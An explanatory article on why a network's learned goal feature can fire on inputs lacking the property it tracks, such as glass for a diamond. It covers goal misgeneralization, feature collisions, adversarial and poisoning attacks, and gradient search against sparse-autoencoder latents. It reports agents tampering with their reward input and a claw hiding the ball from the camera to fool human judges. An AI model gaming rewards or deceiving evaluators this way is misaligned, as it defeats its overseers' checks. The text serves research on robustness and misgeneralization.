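# How inputs can satisfy a network's learned goal feature without the property it tracked

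## Goals defined over features and goals defined over the world

A machine-learning system's goal can be defined as a condition on the world, such as a diamond lying on a tray, or as a score that a neural network computes from a picture of the tray. Engineers mostly want the first kind of goal but build the second, because a machine can observe the tray only through its sensors. In familiar situations, the two goals agree well enough that nobody notices the difference. In other situations, the network can give a high score to something that is not a diamond.

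A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. A training program shows the network examples, measures how well it does, and adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from, together with how common each situation is. An input unlike anything in that range is off-distribution, and training did not establish how the network should respond to it.

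Many networks contain an encoder, a part that turns a raw observation (such as the pixels of a photograph) into a list of numbers. Later parts of the network work only from that list. A feature is a quantity inside the network, such as the activation of one neuron or the extent to which the network's activity points along some direction. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits among its meanings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature for a concept both to predict the concept's presence and to affect what the network does. The causal requirement matters for goals because a feature that later parts of the network don't use cannot influence the network's behavior.

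An agent is a system that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward, a number that a formula, a person or another network assigns as the agent acts.

### Two ways to write the same goal

Suppose engineers want a robot that fetches diamonds. Diamond is a convenient example because chemistry settles what it is: Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Let P(s) be the statement that, in state s of the world, the robot's tray holds a stone made of such carbon. The goal over the world is then

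U(s) = 1 if P(s) holds, and 0 otherwise.

The robot has no way to evaluate U directly. Its camera supplies an observation o(s), the encoder φ turns the observation into features, and a final function g reads a score from the features:

V(s) = g(φ(o(s))).

The function g can be very simple, for instance 1 if a single feature exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The engineers photograph trays of cut diamonds, trays of pebbles, and empty trays, and a laboratory confirms each label. The engineers don't think to include cut glass. After training, the network has a goal feature that is active for every photo of diamonds in the data and inactive for every other photo.

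| What is on the tray | In the training data? | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Grey pebble | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cut glass | no | 0 | 1 |
| Rough diamond with a dull surface | no | 1 | 0 |

The cut glass is a false activation because the goal feature is active but P, the property it tracked, is absent. The rough diamond is the opposite error. A robot that seeks high V has every reason to pick up the glass, but it will pass by the diamond, and the engineers lose a stone.

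Some real agents have goals of this kind. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use an agent called PlaNet to illustrate what a goal inside a network might be. PlaNet has three learned parts. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, one predicts which state will follow from an action, and one assigns a reward to a state. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. Because its state estimate draws on the whole history, o(s) has to stand for that history and not for a single image. The "states" that PlaNet scores are lists of numbers from its own encoder, so its planning maximizes a V. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward part of such an agent has a systematic bias, improving the prediction part can make the agent's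 behavior worse, because it plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

The notation assumes that someone can identify the goal feature and name the property, neither of which is easy in practice. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several ways the network represents it. U and V can differ whether or not anyone has located the feature, but the difference is much easier to follow when the feature and the property are both specified.

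### Why training does not tell them apart

Any test that uses only the first three rows of the table gives the same result for U and V. More data of the same kind or a better optimizer does not help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case using two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies toward some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting weights.

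The engineers could of course include some glass. How much would they need? Let ε be the probability that a training example is one on which U and V disagree:

ε = Pr(U(s) ≠ V(s)), with s drawn from the training distribution.

A network that computes V in place of U is wrong on a fraction ε of the examples. If one photograph in a thousand shows glass, learning V lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and a training process that stops slightly short of perfect accuracy may never correct the error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. When the situations that separate a proxy goal from the true one are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy is approximately optimal by the usual standard of average reward. The paper studies training that instead minimizes the largest expected regret, where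 regret is the gap between the reward an agent obtained and the best it could have obtained. This gives a rare situation its full weight, and the paper proves that policies close to optimal by this measure are robust to the failure. The method still needs a training process that can produce the separating situation, so it can't correct the error about glass if glass can never appear in front of the camera.

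An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that training can contain the relevant information without determining which goal an agent learns. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters during training, and they behaved as intended.

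### Wrong goals, false activations and tampering

A robot that brings back the wrong object may have gone wrong in any of three ways, which call for different repairs.

A network may have learned a different goal from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Similarly, a maze-running agent that had always found its cheese in the top right corner kept going there after the cheese was moved. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the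 problem, which is encouraging because the theory guarantees little about rare cases. The diamond robot would fail in this way if every diamond in its training photographs lay on black velvet and it learned to fetch velvet.

Alternatively, the network may have learned the feature the engineers wanted, but something else activates it too. The robot recognizes diamonds on velvet, on wood and in poor light, but it also accepts cut glass. This is false activation in the strict sense, since the reward was correct, the camera works, and the feature tracks diamonds.

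Someone, possibly the agent, may also interfere with the measurement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with its input. In its example of input tampering, an agent in a grid of tiles earns reward for each diamond it observes in a goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its own view by stepping on a particular tile. It collects the most reward by covering the whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Some proposals are meant to remove the incentive for this self-deception. For example, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of its environment instead of from its observations.

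Everitt and colleagues explicitly treat misjudged states as a separate problem. If a reward function gives some states high reward they don't deserve, an agent can gain reward by visiting them while the relation between the world and the sensor stays as the designers intended. Glass on the tray is an example of this, but a photograph of a diamond over the lens is not, because the photograph changes that relation.

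The boundary is less sharp than this implies, because what counts as tampering depends on how much variation the designers meant to allow. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and nobody would call that tampering. Ngo and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which people watched a simulated claw and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The camera was intact and the claw moved normally, so this looks like a false activation in the human judges. But the policy exploited the camera's line of sight, which a stricter designer might count as interference with the input.

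There is a more serious objection to the other boundary, between a wrong goal and a false activation. If the network learned to detect glittering facets, then glass activates that feature correctly, and the engineers gave it the wrong name. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features that a separate network had extracted from the language model Llama 3.1, each with a short description written by another model. One feature, described as "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin" because it tracked the fragment "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead. It seems more accurate to call this a spelling feature than a coffee feature with a strange exception. The paper doesn't settle whether failures of this sort come from a feature that combines several concepts or from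 a bad description. Another feature in the same model fits the name "coffee feature" much better, since it responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a text came to the subject.

A reasonable way to test the distinction is to vary the property and its surroundings separately. If the feature hardly changes when the diamond is removed and the velvet stays, the network learned something else. If the feature keeps responding to the diamond across new backgrounds and angles, and also responds to glass, it is fair to call it a diamond feature with false activations. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on the part of their CoinRun agent that estimates future reward. Its estimate rose near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference, so the agent had not learned the coin as its goal.

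Results will often fall between these extremes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, some for one such goal and some for two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, most of which had never served as goals. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared something with their training goal, and shape generally counted for more than colour. Colour counted for more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. In neither experiment did the reward specify whether shape or colour should take priority. A partial match to the training goal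 can evidently be enough to attract an agent, and which part has to match seems to depend on details that no designer chose for that purpose.

A false activation of V can cause either of two failures, depending on where V is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns a different goal even if the objective is perfect. Both can happen at once. If V is a reward model, a network trained to score outputs and then used as the objective, glass earns full marks in training, so the goal is misspecified. If V is inside the agent and the laboratory assigns the reward, the robot brings glass even though it scores badly for doing so, which is misgeneralization.

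### When a false activation does harm

A false activation by itself hurts nobody. Glass in a shop window across town makes no difference to a robot that never leaves the building. For harm to follow, several things have to be true together:

1. False activations exist. Some state has a high V and lacks P. The table above assumes as much, but for any actual network it needs showing.
2. Search can find them. They might exist and be so scattered that no affordable procedure would ever come across one.
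3. Selection favours them. If diamonds score 0.99 and glass 0.90, choosing the highest score yields diamonds. The fakes have to be well represented among the top scorers, where the choice gets made.
4. The agent's actions can reach them. A search over pixels may produce an image that fools the encoder and that no arrangement of objects in front of the camera could reproduce.
5. Something pushes toward them. A training process, a planner, an outside attacker or the agent's own motives must be working to raise V. A network that only labels photographs for a catalogue makes mistakes about glass without seeking any out.

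These conditions can fail independently. A robot that sorts the output of a single mine may have an encoder that makes many errors and still never encounter glass. The same robot, told to fill its tray in a street market, needs no clever search because every stall has glass. If its planner also subtracts a small penalty for effort, the robot takes whichever is nearer, since glass and diamond both score 1.

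## Why different states can produce the same feature

A goal feature reduces everything the robot observes to one number, so many observations must share each value. The preimage of a value is the set of all inputs that the function maps to it. If the diamond on the tray scores 5, the preimage of 5 contains that diamond, many other diamonds, and anything else that scores 5. The engineers photographed and labelled only a small part of that set.

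### A score that leaves out hardness

Suppose the robot has a scratch probe as well as a camera, and its network describes each object by three numbers: shine, transparency and hardness. The goal feature is a weighted sum of these with weights (1, 1, 0):

V = 1 × shine + 1 × transparency + 0 × hardness.

A diamond described by (3, 2, 9) scores 3 + 2 = 5, and a glass bead described by (4, 1, 2) scores 4 + 1 = 5. The probe correctly measured their difference in hardness, 9 versus 2, but hardness has zero weight in the score.

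Training didn't push the network to give hardness any weight, because the network could classify the training examples without it. If the pebbles in the training set are near (0, 0, 6), a network with weights (1, 1, 0) and a cutoff of 4 separates every diamond from every pebble. Weights (0, 0, 1) with a cutoff of 8 would work equally well, as would any number of mixtures of the two.

The objects that score exactly 5 form a plane in the space of the three numbers. Starting from the diamond, one can change the hardness to any value, or trade a unit of shine for a unit of transparency, and stay on the plane. The training diamonds occupied a small patch of the plane around (3, 2, 9). Over the rest of the plane, the score is a by-product of weights that training fitted to those diamonds and the pebbles.

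Real encoders map far more inputs to the same output. Caffenet, the image classifier that Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) studied in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, takes in 154,587 numbers per image and has 4,096 at one of its last layers. When a smooth function turns n numbers into k, the inputs that share an output typically form a set of at least n − k dimensions, which here is 150,491. Counting dimensions shows only that this set is large. Most of those directions may lead to specks of noise or a different background, and experiments are needed to find out how many lead to glass.

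### Collisions, near collisions and invariances

Two inputs x and x′ collide exactly if φ(x) = φ(x′). They nearly collide if φ(x) and φ(x′) are so close that the rest of the network responds to both the same way. An invariance is broader than either, since it is a whole family of changes that leave the features unchanged. For example, the diamond feature above is invariant to hardness.

Engineers want many invariances, since a diamond detector that failed whenever someone dimmed the lights would be useless. It also does no harm if two photographs of diamonds produce the same feature. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) separates good invariances from bad ones using an oracle, a judge who always knows the true class. For the robot, the oracle is the chemistry laboratory. The network is too invariant if a change alters the oracle's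 verdict but not the network's response. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar adversarial input, where a tiny change flips the network's response but not the oracle's verdict. One glass bead can illustrate both failures, depending on the starting point. If someone polishes a rejected bead slightly until the robot accepts it, they have exploited excessive sensitivity. Starting with a diamond and replacing its material with glass while the score stays at 5 exploits excessive invariance.

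Sabour and colleagues made near collisions on purpose. Given a source image s and a guide image t of something else, they searched for an image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖², with no pixel value further than δ from its value in s.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty for leaving a base image b:

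‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the features toward the target, and the second keeps the input looking like the base. Suppose the base is a dull bead b = (2, 1, 2), which scores 3 on the toy feature, and the target score is 5. With β = 0.1, the minimum is at about (2.95, 1.95, 2), which scores 4.9. The search made the bead shinier and clearer but left its hardness at 2, because changing the hardness would have increased the second term without reducing the first.

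Sabour and colleagues altered a source photograph to bring its features close to those of a different photograph, the guide. They let each pixel value move by at most 10 on a scale of 255, which is hard to see. Across 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave the altered source the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the source's own. The altered image's features were often closer to the guide's than any other image's were. With one kind of random weights, the search brought the late-layer features as close to the guide's as it did in the trained network, so the architecture probably accounts for part of the effect. The method sometimes failed, including on some handwritten digits and on a network further trained on a narrow set of pictures.

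It is fair to object that nature does not produce images like these. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that early layers of image networks are largely invertible, and that the known ways of fooling these networks need noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. The objection does not apply to the glass bead, which needs no noise.

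### Networks that use too little of what they see

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that keeps all the information about an image until its final step. The main part of the network is bijective, so each image corresponds to exactly one list of numbers, as long as the image's own list of pixel values, and running the network backwards recovers the image. The classifier uses the first numbers in the list as class scores and does not use the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, the network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as a standard network of the time.

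They then took the class scores from one photograph and the nuisance variables from another, joined them, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but all 1,000 class scores exactly matched those of the first. They could combine almost any visible content with any pattern of scores this way. An approximate version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary, non-bijective network.

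The paper attributes the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a network gives to the right label. Once a few features predict the label, using more of them barely lowers the loss. To test this, the researchers added cues that gave away the label to images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits visible. In the first version, the cue was the position of a single bright pixel. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images, but it got 74% of the test images wrong when the researchers removed the pixel. In the second version, the cue was a background texture, and the error rate reached 88% when they shuffled the textures.

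Their remedy adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes label information into the scores. In the bijective network, this training cut the error from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test.

That is still a lot of errors, but the remedy has the unusual advantage of not needing any glass in the robot's training set. Hardness predicts the label in that set (9 for diamonds, 6 for pebbles), so the second classifier could use it to predict the label, and training would make the score depend on hardness. With weights (1, 1, 1), the diamond scores 14, the pebble 6 and the bead 7, so a cutoff of 10 keeps the bead out. A much shinier bead at (8, 4, 2) would still pass, because it scores 14 like the diamond.

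### What else the network accepts

Jacobsen and colleagues chose which content to attach to the scores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues investigated what the preimage contains when nobody steers the search toward a particular wrong answer. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system represents identically, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. For model metamers, the system is a neural network.

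The researchers selected 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories, and recorded a network's activations for each photograph at several stages. To make a matching image, called a metamer, they adjusted random noise over 24,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph at the chosen stage. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of random image pairs matched each other, and if the network put both in the same category. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

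People recognized ordinary photographs correctly about 89% of the time. They could also recognize metamers from the early stages, which look much like the originals. Their accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last ones, although the networks classified these metamers as well as they classified the photographs. Many of the late metamers resemble static. The same decline occurred with metamers from all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, two networks trained to recognize spoken words, and several networks trained without labels.

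These results concern late stages, where a goal feature would usually be. They also suggest that a typical member of the preimage doesn't resemble glass and isn't something a robot could put on its tray. However, the search used to sample the preimage only approximates the activations, and it may favour some parts of the preimage over others.

In adversarial training, engineers generate small misleading changes to a network's inputs and teach it to give the right answer anyway. People recognized metamers from networks trained this way significantly more often than those from standard vision networks, while training with random changes of the same size brought no such benefit. But late metamers remained harder to recognize than photographs in every network, and across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness had no significant correlation with how recognizable the metamers were.

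*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports a drawback of the same kind of training. Classifiers trained to withstand all changes up to a certain size were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. A network that has learned to ignore every small change will also ignore the small changes that alter the true class. The two findings are compatible because one comes from starting at noise and the other from looking for class changes close to a real image. An engineer who adopts adversarial training should test for both.

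Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard model. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network rather than to the task. An easy check, then, is to run whatever one encoder accepts through a second, independently trained encoder. This would catch much of the static. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images, but usually not with the guide's label, so a second network would often disagree with the first even when it was also wrong. The check does little to catch glass if both encoders were trained on the same diamonds and pebbles.

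### How hard collisions are to find

A collision that exists may still be very hard to find. Cryptographers rely on functions with this property, which they call collision resistance, and two recent papers ask whether a neural network can have it. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, separate three tasks:

- Inversion: given an output, find any input that produces it.
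- Second preimage: given one input, find a different input with the same output.
- Collision finding: find any two different inputs with the same output.

Finding any two inputs that produce the same feature is easier than finding a match for a given input, because the searcher chooses both. Someone who needs a fake for a particular diamond has to match a given input, so a proof that such pairs are easy to find would not show that the fake is easy to find.

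The 2025 paper studies a single layer whose response switches back and forth between −1 and 1 as its input grows. In its version, the unknowns are the network's weights and the outputs are labels, but the mathematics has the same form. It finds an overlap gap in the collisions, meaning that no collection of them has only intermediate distances between its members. Gaps like this defeat algorithms that respond smoothly to small changes in the problem. Part of the analysis uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, and two attacks the researchers tried stopped working even before the predicted threshold.

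*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves results in both directions. Its network takes an input of n values, each −1 or 1, multiplies it by a random matrix A and applies an activation function to get an output of m values, also −1 or 1. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2ᵐ possible outputs, so if m is smaller than n, collisions must exist, and an output has 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ inputs on average. The paper restricts the input values to −1 and 1 because collisions are trivial when inputs can vary continuously. In that case, any change that A maps to zero, such as a change in the bead's hardness, produces one.

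The first result concerns activations that are constant above some threshold κ. If m/n is small and κ is not too large, an efficient algorithm finds two inputs that differ in a fixed fraction of their positions but produce the same output. The inputs have opposite signs in the first block of positions and identical signs in the rest, and the algorithm chooses the signs so that every intermediate value is above κ for both inputs. The activation therefore gives the same values for both, and so does every later layer.

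The second result concerns activations that switch sign many times at random points. If the switching region is wide enough and there are enough switches, any algorithm that fixes the inputs one at a time has an exponentially small chance of finding two well-separated inputs that collide. It is an open question whether other kinds of algorithm also fail.

These theorems offer little hope of building a diamond detector that nobody can fool. They cover a single layer with random weights, and the hardness result assumes an activation that few people would choose for a network they had to train. They are also about matching every output exactly, while a fake diamond only has to get one score over a cutoff.

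### Collisions while something is being optimized

Near collisions can also harm a search that isn't designed to find them. *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization* (Zhang, Nord and Chen, 2022) studies Bayesian optimization, a way of improving something when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. A program fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, uses it to choose the next point, measures that point and repeats. When the inputs are complicated, a neural network first maps each one to a point in a smaller latent space, and the program fits the statistical model there.

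If that network maps a good input and a bad input to nearly the same point, the statistical model gets two conflicting values for one location. It treats the conflict as noise, and its choices get worse, particularly when the collision is near the best region. The training loss doesn't reveal these collisions. In one of the paper's examples, a network with many collisions and one with fewer had similar losses and similar errors on the training data. Making the network larger often didn't help.

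The proposed fix is a penalty on pairs. For inputs with measured values yᵢ and yⱼ and latent positions zᵢ and zⱼ, it is

pᵢⱼ = max(λ|yᵢ − yⱼ| − |zᵢ − zⱼ|, 0).

λ sets how far apart two inputs with different values should be in the latent space. If the diamond is worth 1, the bead is worth 0, and both sit at 5 in that space, the distance between them is 0. With λ = 2, the penalty is 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, so training will push them apart. Inputs of similar value can stay close together, so the network can keep useful invariances.

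The penalty can be computed only for a bead that someone has already measured. Bayesian optimization supplies these measurements because the program receives the true value of whatever it picks. A robot that scores its own success by V gets no such correction, so when it picks up the bead and reads a score of 5, it has no record of the error.

### The objection that language models lose nothing

The strongest evidence that networks don't merge their inputs comes from language models. A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that write text, reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at each one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the function from prompts to the hidden state at the last token is injective,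 meaning that different prompts always give different hidden states.

For two different prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states when the model has weights θ. The model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last hidden state. Gradient descent steps can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so this probability is still zero after training.

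In experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model. They then took ten prompts whose hidden states were especially close, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at every position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token.

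The theorem covers only finite sets of prompts and assumes exact arithmetic, and the paper leaves vision models for future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's components are not injective on their own. If the input can be arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens, one that reproduces the model's output need not resemble the original at all. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measures how far apart the hidden states of different prompts are. If the closest two hidden states in a set are a distance m apart, any disturbance smaller than m/2 keeps all of them distinct, but some larger ones merge a pair. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions among the sampled prompts, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few.

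Still, the result is a serious objection to any claim that a language model cannot tell two texts apart because its features merged them. But a goal feature is one number read from the hidden state, so two inputs can give the same value even when the map from inputs to hidden states is injective. For example, the diamond (3, 2, 9) and the bead (4, 1, 2) are about 7.1 apart, but a readout with weights (1, 1, 0) gives 5 for both.

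Stated that way, the reply is weaker than it seems, because an exact tie depends on the last weight being exactly zero. With weights (1, 1, 0.001), the diamond scores 5.009 and the bead 5.002. By the same reasoning that Nikolaou and colleagues use, almost any choice of readout weights gives a different score to each of finitely many distinct hidden states, so even a readout that produces a single number can be injective in exact arithmetic.

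Computers don't use exact arithmetic, though. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, but a 32-bit score can take at most about 4.3 billion values, so an enormous number of prompts must share a score. More fundamentally, an object doesn't need to tie with the diamond to satisfy the goal. The robot selects an object that scores above a cutoff, or the one that scores highest, and injectivity doesn't constrain which object scores higher. With weights (1, 1, 0.001), every object has its own score, but the robot still takes a slightly clearer glass bead at (4, 1.5, 2) because its score of 5.502 beats the diamond's.

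The bijective network of Jacobsen and colleagues is a direct test of the reply. It was injective by construction on all images, not only on a finite set, yet its 1,000 class scores stayed fixed while the visible content changed completely. A goal feature would usually consist of far fewer than 1,000 numbers.

Injectivity makes a repair easier. If the hidden state still contains the hardness, engineers can train a better readout without rebuilding the encoder. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a classifier on the variables their network had left unused, it performed even better than the original scores. But the engineers would still have to know that hardness matters, or have examples that show it. And if the robot has only a camera, and the bead and the diamond look the same in the photograph, no readout can separate them.

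## How search over inputs activates a feature

Anyone who has a network's weights can search for an input that activates a chosen feature. The usual method, gradient ascent, uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the feature f(x) for the current input x.
2. Differentiate f with respect to the input. The result, the gradient ∇f(x), contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the feature rises as that pixel gets brighter.
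3. Take a step uphill by replacing x with x + α∇f(x), where α sets the size of the step.
4. Project the result back into the allowed range. For example, if a pixel has become brighter than white, set it to white.

On the toy feature, shine plus transparency, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) everywhere. Suppose the search starts from the dull bead (2, 1, 2), which scores 3, takes steps of 0.5, and may move each number at most 0.8 from its starting value. The first step gives (2.5, 1.5, 2), which scores 4. The second gives (3, 2, 2), which exceeds the limit, so the projection brings it back to (2.8, 1.8, 2). This scores 4.6, above the cutoff of 4. The bead's hardness is still 2 because the gradient's hardness component is zero.

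The range of allowed inputs depends on the purpose of the search. In activation maximization, any valid image is allowed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it to raise a classifier's probability for the chosen class until it exceeded 0.9. An attacker who wants a photograph to look unaltered keeps every pixel within a small distance ε of its original value.

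### Aligned changes and random ones

A feature that is a weighted sum of its inputs shows why the search works so well. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the searcher may change each input by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they raise the feature by 1.0. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the feature typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aligned changes move the feature 100 times as far. With n inputs, the ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the image.

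The gradient gives all 10,000 signs at once, while trying more random changes would almost never find enough of them. To move the feature by even 0.5, at least 7,500 of the signs would have to match their weights, which happens by chance less than once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this calculation. If a feature has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the feature by εmn, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. They turned this into a one-step attack that moves every pixel up or down by ε, according to the sign of its gradient. On handwritten digits, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

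A linear classifier with weights w classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. The shortest change to x that reaches the decision boundary has length |w·x|/‖w‖, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains. In the example, ‖w‖ is 1, so an input that scores −1 is a distance of 1 from the boundary. Moving that distance changes each of the input's 10,000 values by only 0.01.

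This is why off-distribution inputs are usually harmless when they are random but not when they are found by search. Salvatore and colleagues report measurements on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for similarity to a short description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise, their search reached 0.6, twice the score of a real photograph. A robot that picked the highest score would generally prefer a real diamond to random noise, but it would prefer the result of the search to the diamond.

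Glass differs from a pebble in just the ways that the diamond feature responds to, so its differences are aligned with the weights rather than random, even when nobody searched for it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were less linear along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions, which counts against near-linearity as the main cause. Searching still has an advantage, because gradient ascent recomputes the gradient after every step and can follow a curved path.

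### Searching through text

A search can't change text in arbitrarily small steps, because tokens are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient gets around this by using the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and a program can differentiate the feature with respect to those numbers. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that keeps the 300 replacements the gradient ranks highest at a given position. The program draws 100 or 200 candidate texts using those replacements, runs the network on each, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current text. It repeats this for 10 to 30 rounds. Searches of this general kind also produce gibberish that reward models score highly, perturbed goal images for robots, and images optimized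 for a model's preferences.

Li and colleagues attacked features that came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a language model's hidden state, in which many concepts are mixed together, and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. From a hidden state h, it computes

z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, and training brings ĥ close to h. As a result, each entry of z, called a latent, tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text, and people name the latent after it. An engineer who wanted a goal feature for "diamond" in a language model might well start with the latent named "diamond".

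The experiments used three language models with 2 to 9 billion weights and four collections of short texts. Each attack replaced one token or added one at the end. The researchers tried every position separately and averaged the results, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better than the reported averages. In untargeted tests, the search looked for the token that most changed a text's latents. In targeted tests, it looked for the token that made them most similar to those of a second, unrelated text.

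Changing one token was often enough to change the overall pattern of active latents. After untargeted attacks, only about 20% to 30% of a text's most active latents were still among the most active. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target text. For example, when the search changed "commit insider trading" to "Ethereum insider trading" in a harmful request, the overlap with a question about analog watches rose from 28.7% to 57.9%.

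A goal feature is more like a single latent, and Li and colleagues tested those too. They could manipulate over 60% of the latents they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch one off. The exception was untargeted activation, where they picked the latents that were least active for the text and the search consistently failed to activate them. They suspect that many of these latents never activate for any input. By contrast, each latent in the targeted tests was known to activate for at least one of the two texts.

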